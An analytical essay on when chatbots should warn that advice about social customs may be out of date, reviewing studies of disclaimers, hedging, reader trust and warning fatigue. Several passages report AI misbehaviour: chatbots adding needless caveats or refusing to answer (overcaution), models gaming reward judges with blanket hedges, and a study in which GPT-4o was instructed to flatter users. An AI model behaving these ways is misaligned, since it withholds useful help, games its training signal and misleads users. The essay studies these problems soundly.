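| Dated statutes, picked from a table of contents | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Dated statutes, picked by similarity of text | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

Answering from their own knowledge, neither model earned full marks for legal reasoning on any question. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should get about half of the outcomes right. Both models did worse than that, as expected if they applied the old rule to questions where the new rule reverses the result. Prior and colleagues conclude that the models mostly applied superseded provisions with confidence, but they do not give a separate count of answers based on the old text.

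The evidence on warnings is a count of refusals. The prompt included a fixed sentence for the model to return if it lacked enough information. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times. The prompt also told both models to rely only on the legal texts provided. This setting provided none, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have refused every question. The count leaves out softer warnings, such as "as of my last information", so models may have flagged the risk a little more often than this count indicates.

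Filtering strictly by date worked best. The software read the date from the question and gave the model only the versions of the law in force on that day. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the filter for some of the questions. Web search was less reliable because it favoured recent pages, which hurt performance on another set of questions that required an older version of the law.

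A date filter needs a collection of texts with start and end dates. An employer could build such a collection from successive versions of its AI policy, and a workplace assistant could then use the version in force to answer the question about the colleague. No such collection exists for thank-you notes.

### A caveat in the wrong place

The opposite error is to give a caveat where nothing relevant is likely to have changed. An example comes from a 2025 forum thread, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, which reports that models often ignore the present when a question names a month but no year. GPT-4.1, asked for one word, answered "Yes" to the title question. Asked about the social status of Black people in Alabama in June, it answered "Enslaved". The model had no system prompt, so it had no date to work from.

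A commenter then asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a single sentence on the Alabama question. Claude first tried to search the web. When the commenter ruled that out, Claude replied that it had no specific information about changes in June 2025 because that was after its January 2025 cutoff.

Claude avoided GPT-4.1's mistake by taking "June" to mean the most recent June and correctly placing that month after its cutoff. But it treated a question about a lasting social condition as a question about the news. A sentence on legal equality and continuing gaps in income would have been as accurate in June as in January. Even at the rate assumed earlier for thank-you notes, one change every 20 years, the chance of a change in five months is 2 percent. Claude also gave a caveat instead of an answer, so the user learned nothing and might have wondered what had happened in June.

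Rules about recent events, such as the one in Anthropic's current prompt, could encourage this error, because naming a recent month makes a question look like it is about events. It is unclear whether a similar rule applied in the commenter's chat.

One exchange is weak evidence. The question was odd, the commenter told the model not to search and to reply in one sentence, and the same model might answer differently on a second try. People also tend to post answers that surprise them, and even a randomly chosen exchange would be consistent with the model answering this way anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent of the time.

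Another commenter couldn't reproduce the original post's results with Claude Sonnet 4. The original poster pointed out that this commenter had used Anthropic's app, where the system prompt includes the date. A missing date may therefore be part of why a model answers as if from another century, while a model given the date may doubt things that haven't changed.

### How often models hedge

Most of the larger counts are of medical disclaimers, which warn that the model isn't a doctor, not that its advice may be out of date. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 500 medical questions, three times each, of models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

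That decline is less clear than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year also differed widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57 percent of answers, compared with 2.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Above all, Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified. They did not count advice to see a doctor.

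For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. They found that 97 percent of the answers told the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. The models made this advice more urgent for serious cases. But three of the four came close to giving a blanket disclaimer, since they also told most patients with minor complaints to see a doctor, although raters had judged online advice sufficient at first.

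Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, measured both kinds of statement in the same 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models. Of these replies, 85 percent recommended a professional and 11 percent contained a disclaimer, with no clear pattern from one generation of models to the next. Much of the disagreement between the two earlier studies therefore probably comes from what they counted.

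Developers' choices also seem to matter a great deal. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, the median model met 8.3 percent of the criteria that called for a disclaimer, and the best met 84.6 percent.

For temporal caveats, it matters more whether models hedge when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) counted the hedges, such as "I think" or "might", that five openly downloadable models added without prompting when answering 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. A hedge was therefore some indication that an answer was wrong, but three quarters of the wrong answers had none.

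When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly guessed, and only about 6 percent of those answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Someone who doesn't describe their office when asking whether to disclose AI help leaves out similar context. The researchers told the models to answer concisely, which may have reduced hedging. They also planned 30 questions about events after the models' cutoffs but did not run them.

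### How training changes the amount of hedging

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers without caveats, the chatbot learns to leave caveats out, even when they are useful.

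*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this argument, on the grounds that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Complaints from users also discourage expressions of uncertainty. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT's most-used model with fewer unnecessary caveats and disclaimers, and said the update reflected user feedback.

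Training can also increase hedging, because reward models only approximate what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and automated judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time and the longer one 60.1 percent of the time. They also often misjudged vague answers. A sentence such as "customs vary and may have changed" makes an answer longer and can hardly be wrong, so a chatbot could learn to add it everywhere.

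*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes a safeguard against this, for a model that writes image captions. The designers wanted to stop the model from gaming an automated judge with systematic hedging, so they reduced the reward *R* as follows:

R′ = R × exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

Here *n* is the number of hedging phrases, *f* is the number allowed without penalty, which grows with caption length, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. If *c* were 0.1, a caption with five hedges over the allowance would lose 39 percent of its reward.

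The same formula would discourage blanket disclaimers in advice. But it counts hedges without checking whether they are justified, and it allows more of them in longer answers. A short answer about AI-written messages could lose reward for a caveat it needs, while a long answer about thank-you notes could include a needless one without penalty. A developer would do better to base the allowance on how quickly the custom changes.

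### A paired test for conventions

The paired questions that Sadi and colleagues used would also suit a test of temporal caveats. Each pair would cover two customs from the same area of life in similar wording, one that changed and one that stayed the same. For example, a question about whether to send a host a thank-you note could be paired with one about whether to tell the host that AI wrote it, if surveys showed that only the second custom had changed.

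Labels for which customs have changed would have to come from dated surveys. Researchers would survey similar groups of people twice, 18 months apart, about many customs, and decide beforehand how large a shift counts as a change. They would then test models whose cutoffs fall near the first survey. Eriksson and colleagues have published suitable questions for everyday behaviour, but their two surveys are twenty years apart, and almost every current model has learned about the changes between them.

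The system prompt would state the model's cutoff and today's date. Each question would appear twice, once with the first survey's date as today's date and once with the second's. On the first date, almost no time has passed since the cutoff, so nearly any caveat about time is unnecessary. On the second, a good model would add caveats mainly to answers about customs that changed.

A caveat is missed when the model gives no warning about a custom that has changed, and needless when the model warns about one that hasn't. Both counts are necessary, as these invented results for 100 pairs show.

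| Behaviour | Missed | Needless | Gap between caveat rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adds a caveat | 100 | 0 | 0 points |
| Adds one to every answer | 0 | 100 | 0 points |
| Targets its caveats | 30 | 15 | 55 points |

The gap is the share of changed customs that got a caveat minus the share of stable ones that did. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the share of answers with a caveat was about 14 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a gap of that size would be roughly 10 points either way, and with 400 pairs about 5.

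Some customs change without warning, as handshakes did in 2020, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for missing those changes. Researchers could report them separately from changes that people were already discussing before the cutoff.

The medical studies suggest counting general reminders, dated statements, named changes and referrals separately, because a single total could be 11 or 85 percent depending on the definition. Models would also need to answer each question several times in their own words, without being given a fixed refusal sentence or told to reply with only a number. A few moral questions would show whether a model adds dates to advice that doesn't need them.

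The surveys would cost the most. Few customs change noticeably in 18 months, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones will. If one in ten did, researchers would need to ask about 1,000 customs to find 100 that had changed.

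## What caveats do to the people who read them

A caveat works if the reader notices it, checks the doubtful part and ends up with better advice. Researchers have mostly measured the end of that process. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI, most of which included wrong answers from the AI. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people checked its answers, and only two examined whether people doubted them.

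In most of the experiments below, people received medical or factual questions and a warning that an answer might be wrong. A warning that an answer may be out of date could affect them differently, so the results apply to advice about manners only by analogy. One experiment, about quarrels between people, is fairly close to the subject of manners.

### Whether readers notice

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed a policy issue with a chatbot. Beforehand, a third of them saw a label identifying it as an AI, a third saw a disclosure that it meant to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. Afterwards, 97.8 percent of the label group reported seeing the label, and 79.1 percent of the disclosure group reported seeing the disclosure. But 29.5 percent of the people who had seen neither also reported an AI label, so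 self-reports overstate how many people notice a message. If people guessed at the same rate about the disclosure, only about 70 percent really noticed it. The disclosure still made the chatbot less persuasive, so a message can be useful even if many readers miss it.

People are no better at reporting whether a caveat influenced them. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study by a high-school student, 52 people rated short pieces of advice that had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was in bold at the end and at 3.12 when there was none. A missing disclaimer can't influence anybody, so the ratings probably reflect little more than a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. One respondent commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem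 aware of its limitations, which increased this person's confidence in it. A model that dates its advice could gain trust in the same way, whether or not the date is right.

### Advice about a real quarrel

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran the experiment closest to social advice. They had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever it was. Each conversation ran to eight messages from the user. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat the whole time, in one of three versions:

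- The chatbot is an AI, not a human.
- It is an AI that may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- The same warning, plus a sentence on the harm this does to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). Neither warning reliably changed how right people felt about the quarrel or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

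Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see an AI without reducing its influence. Their data support a milder version of that conclusion. The warnings lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The smaller effects could be real or due to chance. The evidence is firmer for willingness to make amends, which the longest warning lowered by 0.01 standard deviations. The data make an improvement of more than 0.09 unlikely.

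These banners apply to the whole conversation, so they have the weakness of a blanket disclaimer. They also asked people to give up a flattering view of themselves. Someone who wants to know whether to tell a colleague about AI help has less at stake in either answer, and would probably find a caveat easier to take seriously.

### Fixed notices

Many chatbots show the same notice with every answer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the standard ChatGPT notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their answers. They switched in 15.9 percent of cases with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

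That result is less conclusive than it looks. The students hardly followed the advice, so the notice had little reliance to reduce, as Kıyak and colleagues suggest. The sample was also small, and the results are compatible with anything from the notice halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result from a different notice. About 400 people answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. For some of them, the advice ended with a fixed sentence asking them to verify it because the model might not know their full context.

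On the logic questions, people who had disagreed with bad advice kept their own answer 56 percent of the time with the notice and 44 percent without it. The notice did not make them reject good advice, which they adopted 71 percent of the time with the notice and 66 percent without it, a difference that may be chance. But the notice had no reliable overall benefit on the jar task, and the people who saw it were not significantly more accurate on either task.

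The wording may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Bo's notice gave a reason for doubt that readers could apply to their own case, and it was new to them, while the medical students had probably seen ChatGPT's notice many times. The tasks and the people also differed, so this is a guess. In a review by Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings likewise had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures covered. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail did better. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review cites, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This is the best support from reader experiments for targeted caveats, but the experiment did not include questions about customs.

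### Hedges inside the answer

A hedge in the answer affects readers much more than a notice beside it does. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
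| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 ratings. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4 and 92 percent certainly isn't. For a custom that has probably not changed, "I'm not sure" would be far too strong a caveat, because hardly anyone would follow the advice.

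In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges lead people to better answers. They gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including a web search. Most participants also saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

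| What people saw | Final answer correct when the AI was right | Final answer correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 89% | 40% |
| First-person hedges on half | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised their share of correct answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. People without AI did best, with 74.2 percent correct, because the AI was wrong so often. Current chatbots answer far more than half of such questions correctly, so hedges would prevent fewer errors.

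It is natural to phrase a caveat about manners impersonally, as in "customs may have changed". Kim's results suggest that "my information ends in spring 2026" might affect readers more, because it is about the model. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of people who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. People in the impersonal group more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question. A model that has doubts about AI-written messages could use the first person when the reason is the age of its information, and an impersonal phrase when the reason is real disagreement among colleagues.

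Wording also matters when a model is confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read a model's explanation of an answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between the model's confidence and the reader's the calibration gap. The gap narrowed when the model wrote explanations whose wording matched the probability it had assigned to its answer, and readers also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

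The remedy works only if a model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It may not be a good guide to how old a custom is, since models often misjudge what they know about particular periods. The finding on length applies either way, so a model that writes 300 words on the etiquette of AI at work will probably seem more reliable than one that writes 30, even though both have the same training cutoff.

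### False doubt

A caveat can also do the opposite harm, false doubt, by making someone distrust advice that is still correct. Kim and colleagues could measure how often this happens because they tested hedges on both right and wrong answers. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge cut the share of people who ended up with the correct answer from 95 to 83 percent. When it was wrong, the same kind of hedge raised the share from 33 to 48 percent. First-person hedges lowered the share by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 points when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance, and the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

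People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the AI, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One wrote that the system was "very non-committal", so they didn't feel they could trust it. A needless caveat on a thank-you note could therefore reduce trust in later advice that deserves it. First-person hedges may also have made some people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 44 percent of the people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere still got the question right, compared with 33 percent of those who had never seen one. Impersonal hedges had no such effect.

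Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, but measured only what people thought of an answer. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had a mark for high or low confidence, and one version of the low-confidence plant answer advised the reader to double-check with a gardening resource. The researchers assigned the marks at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

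People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence mark at 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence mark at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received ratings of 3.77 and 3.62 respectively, so the marks, which carried no information, affected ratings as much as correctness did. The low-confidence mark lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount.

Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right. The type of mark no longer affected their trust, but the level of confidence did. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence mark and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. False confidence reduces trust when the reader discovers it. Users who follow outdated advice about manners may never find out that it was wrong, so a chatbot can be overconfident about etiquette for a long time without losing their trust.

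### Whether readers check

A caveat about a custom is most useful if it leads the reader to look something up or ask somebody. Kim and colleagues found that people in the group with first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. But they did not click the AI's links more often on hedged answers, and overall the groups with hedges did not check significantly more than the group without.

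Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) borrowed much of Kim's design for *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and recorded what people clicked. The 192 participants, all with a university degree and experience with language models, each answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. They could follow its links or use a search panel. Some saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each claim, or red shading on the most uncertain words.

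| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One percentage | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Percentage for each claim | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and the diagram with a percentage for each claim made them check less. People who saw it clicked fewer links and ran web searches on 25 percent of questions instead of 34 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let them judge the answer without leaving the page. Shading had the unwanted effect of making people agree with the AI more, possibly because the words without shading looked safe.

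Targeted caveats carry the same risk. If a model names one doubtful point, such as whether to mention AI help when giving feedback on a colleague's work, the reader may conclude that everything else in the answer is current. That conclusion could be wrong, especially if the model's knowledge of manners stops well before its stated cutoff. Unlike the diagram, which gave people a number to read, a targeted caveat can suggest someone to ask. None of these experiments tested whether that difference makes people more likely to check.

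Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, and 947 said they verify chatbots' answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. Looking up more information online was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common. Seventy-nine percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 58 percent thought so for relationship and family advice. In interviews for the same study, one participant said they would click on a source but probably not when in a rush. Someone hurrying to send an email before a meeting may not check either.

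Checking doesn't guarantee a better answer either. One of Villavicencio's participants reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right.

### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings that appear often and seldom matter. Bo and colleagues worry that because of it, their notice, which helped on the logic questions, might not keep helping in long-term use. They propose varying such notices or showing them only where errors are common.

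They did not test the idea, and the other experiments here can't settle it because each was a single short session. Kim's participants saw four hedges in about twenty minutes, and Warren's saw one screenshot. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a week would see more than 500 blanket disclaimers in a year. The good results above may therefore show how people react to a caveat while it is still new. The medical students' indifference to ChatGPT's notice could be a sign of fatigue, but their low opinion of the advice would explain it just as well.

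People learn to ignore warnings such as computer pop-ups and storm sirens, but a caveat in a chat answer differs from both. A pop-up blocks the screen until the user responds, so even inattentive people have to act, and they learn to click it away. A caveat doesn't stop the reader, which makes it less annoying but easier to skip.

Readers rarely find out whether a caveat that a custom may have changed was needed, since a colleague they offend may never mention it. This makes it harder for them to judge such caveats than to learn how often a storm siren is wrong, and they may not notice when a model places its caveats well. They are most likely to recognise a caveat as needless when they already know the custom, as most people do with thank-you notes. If a model adds the same disclaimer to every answer about customs, these needless uses may teach readers to ignore it when it matters.

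Readers may also tire of targeted caveats more slowly, because each one names a different custom and so the wording varies. A model that opened every caveat with "As of spring 2026" would lose some of this benefit.

A chatbot company could test whether caveats lose their effect with repetition by giving some users blanket disclaimers, some targeted caveats and some none, over several months. It could then compare how often people search or open a source after their first caveat and after their fiftieth. The most useful check on manners is asking the person concerned, which logs wouldn't record, so the company would also have to ask users a week later what they did. The group without caveats would matter most for interpreting those answers, since some people report warnings they never saw.

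## When a caveat is worth its cost

Most caveats about outdated manners turn out to be unnecessary, because most customs don't change within a year or two. A caveat can still be worth adding if it occasionally saves the reader from a bad mistake. The greater its drawbacks, such as leading people to abandon good advice, the more often it has to prevent such mistakes.

### The basic calculation

If reading time is the only cost, a caveat pays when

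p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is outdated, and q is the chance that the caveat then leads the reader to a better answer. L is the loss that the better answer avoids, and c is the burden of reading the caveat.

For a model whose knowledge of manners ended 18 months ago, the rates of change assumed earlier give a p of 0.07 for the thank-you note and 0.45 for the AI-written message. The other values and the unit of cost are invented. Suppose following outdated advice costs 20 units, reading a caveat costs 0.5 and q is 0.3. A caveat on the thank-you note is then worth 0.07 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.42, slightly less than it costs. A caveat on the AI-written message is worth 0.45 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.7, more than five times its cost.

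With these numbers, a caveat is worth including whenever p is above c/(qL), or 8.3 percent. The thank-you note is just below that threshold, but it would warrant a caveat if L were 24, perhaps because the aunt takes offence easily.

A q of 0.3 is plausible because the reader has to notice the caveat, decide to check, find a current answer and act on it. If readers complete each step three times in four, q is about 0.32. Suggesting whom to ask makes a current answer easier to find, which can justify a few extra words.

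### Adding false doubt

A caveat can also make someone drop advice that is still correct. The expected cost is (1 − p) × d × B, where d is the chance that the reader drops good advice and B is what that advice was worth. The full condition is

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × d × B

Suppose that d is 0.1 and B is 10.

| | Thank-you note | AI-written message |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.42 | 2.70 |
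| Cost of reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of false doubt | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Net value of the caveat | −1.01 | +1.65 |

False doubt does more harm on the thank-you note because the advice is more likely to be right. The result for the note is also no longer close, since L would have to exceed 68 to justify a caveat. The lowest p that justifies a caveat rises from 8 to 21 percent. The AI-written message still justifies a caveat even if the model's knowledge of manners extends to its April 2026 cutoff, because p would then be 23 percent.

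Real readers may respond to a caveat less than this. With q and d set to the effects that Kim and colleagues measured for first-person hedges on medical questions, a caveat on the AI-written message has a net value of only 0.03. With the larger effects of impersonal hedges, the net value is 0.19. Those hedges didn't say what might be wrong or where to check, so a targeted caveat could do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

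The placement of a caveat can matter more than whether people respond to it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI must pick it out, but the person can't see which piece it chose. They showed 210 people in Britain recorded moves by GPT-4.1, an older model, and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI's message described the chosen piece in all three conditions below.

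| Where the message included a hedge | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 57% | 79% |
| On about half of the wrong moves, which the researchers picked | 36% | 74% |
| Wherever GPT-4.1 had reported high uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

Hedges based on the model's uncertainty reduced justified acceptance by 19 points and mistaken acceptance by only 7. If 45 percent of the moves were wrong, with the same L and B as before, the gain would be 0.63 and the loss 1.02, even without counting the effort of reading the hedges. GPT-4.1's reported uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing the right moves from the wrong ones. A model that guesses which customs have changed could do similar harm, because readers take its caveats seriously.

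### When readers stop listening

The calculation so far treats q as fixed, but q probably falls as caveats become more common. If constant disclaimers cut q to 0.05, the caveat on the AI-written message yields only 0.45, which no longer justifies even the effort of reading it. A needless caveat on a thank-you note therefore also makes caveats less useful to the reader in later conversations.

Weather forecasters have the same problem. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith estimate that running to the flock cost the villagers $60 of work, while losing three sheep would cost $600. By that calculation, the boy should have called whenever he thought a wolf was more than 10 percent likely, even though as many as nine calls in ten might then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false calls.

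Roulston and Smith then assume that more people heed warnings when the forecaster sets a higher threshold t, the probability above which a warning goes out. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals t, all probabilities are equally common and taking precautions costs almost nothing. The benefit of the warnings is then proportional to t × (1 − t²), the share of people who comply times the share of disasters that come with a warning. Raising the threshold increases the first share and reduces the second, and their product is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58 percent. If everyone always complied, the forecaster should warn at almost any probability.

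With a 58 percent threshold, even the AI-written message would get no caveat. In another of Roulston and Smith's examples, people are more tolerant of false alarms and the best threshold is about 30 percent, so the message would get one. The right threshold for a chatbot therefore depends heavily on how quickly its readers lose patience, and they acknowledge that this is poorly understood even for weather.

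Research is divided on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) cites a study in which tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. It also cites an experiment on salting icy roads in which false alarms barely affected compliance, and a survey in which people who perceived more false alarms took more precautions. Supporters of frequent caveats can fairly say that warning fatigue is not inevitable.

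In a flood simulation by Sawada and colleagues, trust rose after each correct warning and fell after each false alarm or missed flood. A run of false alarms left a community badly prepared for a flood some years later, even though the warning for that flood was accurate. Trust mattered most where floods were rare, because forecasters had few chances to regain it. A language model that adds caveats about manners has even fewer chances to regain trust.

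A warning can also make people more aware of a problem without changing what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as overconfidence and flattery. After two weeks, nearly all reported more awareness of possible harms and found the flags minimally disruptive, but this awareness did not necessarily change their behaviour. In the calculation, awareness matters only if it raises q.

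### The case for frequent caveats

One argument for frequent caveats is that a chatbot gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, so an outdated answer can mislead many people. Readers of an outdated etiquette column can compare its advice with another column's. If offices now expect people to label AI-written messages, a model that advises against it gives the wrong advice to everyone who asks from those offices.

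Opponents can reply that scale also multiplies the burden of caveats, since a million people might read a needless one about thank-you notes. A developer can also correct a model's repeated mistake everywhere by adding a sentence to the system prompt, but only after learning that the convention has changed.

Supporters also argue that readers can't see how old the advice is. Unlike a dated newspaper column, a chatbot's answer looks as if it reflects today's customs. A company could avoid repeating the caveat by displaying the training cutoff once in the app, but people tend to overlook fixed notices, and a date alone doesn't show that the advice about AI is the part to check.

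A third party often bears part of the loss. The person who asks the chatbot decides whether to read the caveat, but the colleague is hurt on finding out that a chatbot wrote a personal message. If that hurt counts for another 20 units, L is 40, and the caveat on the thank-you note yields 0.84, which outweighs the effort of reading it but not the harm from false doubt. False doubt can also hurt third parties, such as the aunt who never gets a note because a caveat made it sound old-fashioned. Counting her loss raises B, so including third parties doesn't automatically favour more caveats.

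The strongest argument for frequent caveats is that outdated advice can do far more harm than an unnecessary warning. The Substack writer worldspiritsockpuppet points out that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth one rescue. On the numbers used here, one needed caveat justifies 11 needless ones if we count only the time spent reading them, and fewer than four if we also count the false doubt they create. Embarrassment at work is seldom a hundred times worse than reading a sentence. The argument for a caveat is much stronger when the harm might be that large, as when a chatbot drafts an apology after a serious quarrel.

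### The case against them

The best argument against frequent caveats is warning fatigue. Supporters can answer that the fatigue comes from repetitive wording and poor placement, and that the evidence on false alarms is mixed. But they would still need to show that readers keep checking when caveats are frequent and varied, and no long experiment has shown this.

Another objection is that a blanket disclaimer protects the company more than the reader. The company can easily add a line saying that information may be out of date, and if the advice goes wrong, it can say that it warned people. The reader still has the same doubtful advice and now gets the blame for following it. This objection is much weaker against a targeted caveat, because a model that names what may have changed can be wrong about that too. Leaving out the caveat also wouldn't make the company more accountable.

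Some readers find caveats condescending because they already know that customs change and don't need repeated reminders. Supporters can reply that these readers still don't know when the model's information ends. A phrase like "as of April 2026" gives them that date without a lecture.

Caveats can also replace advice. Someone about to send a message has to decide whether to mention the chatbot, and "customs vary and may have changed" doesn't help them decide. Supporters reply that a caveat can accompany a clear recommendation, and that OpenAI ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. That reply works only if the recommendation comes first and the caveat doesn't undermine it.

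Users complain about both errors and excessive caution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a late 2025 survey in which 170 chatbot users described their biggest frustration. Of their answers, 22.4 percent mentioned false information, 15.3 percent over-restriction, and 7.6 percent wordiness, including long preambles. According to the survey, more cautious and hedged answers reduce errors but increase complaints about restriction. The respondents were mostly daily users, many of them software developers, and none of these categories is specifically about outdated advice. Still, they mentioned false information about three times as often as wordiness, so these complaints are a poor reason to remove every caveat.

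### OpenAI's March 2026 update

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said used fewer unnecessary caveats. OpenAI said users had found the older model overly cautious or preachy.

According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, people on Reddit said ChatGPT made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’* describes complaints that ChatGPT answered simple questions with a long list of its limitations. These complaints support the argument about condescension, but they concern reassurance, refusals and safety warnings. Neither article mentions users who objected to advice that came with a date.

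OpenAI's own examples show how different those things are. Asked about the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, the older model began with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, while the new one went straight to the physics. Asked why the user couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model opened by saying that the user wasn't broken. The new one left this out and gave nine reasons, most of them claims about how people in the city date now, with no dates or sources. OpenAI presents this answer as an improvement, and its tone is better, but its claims about dating conventions could go out of date.

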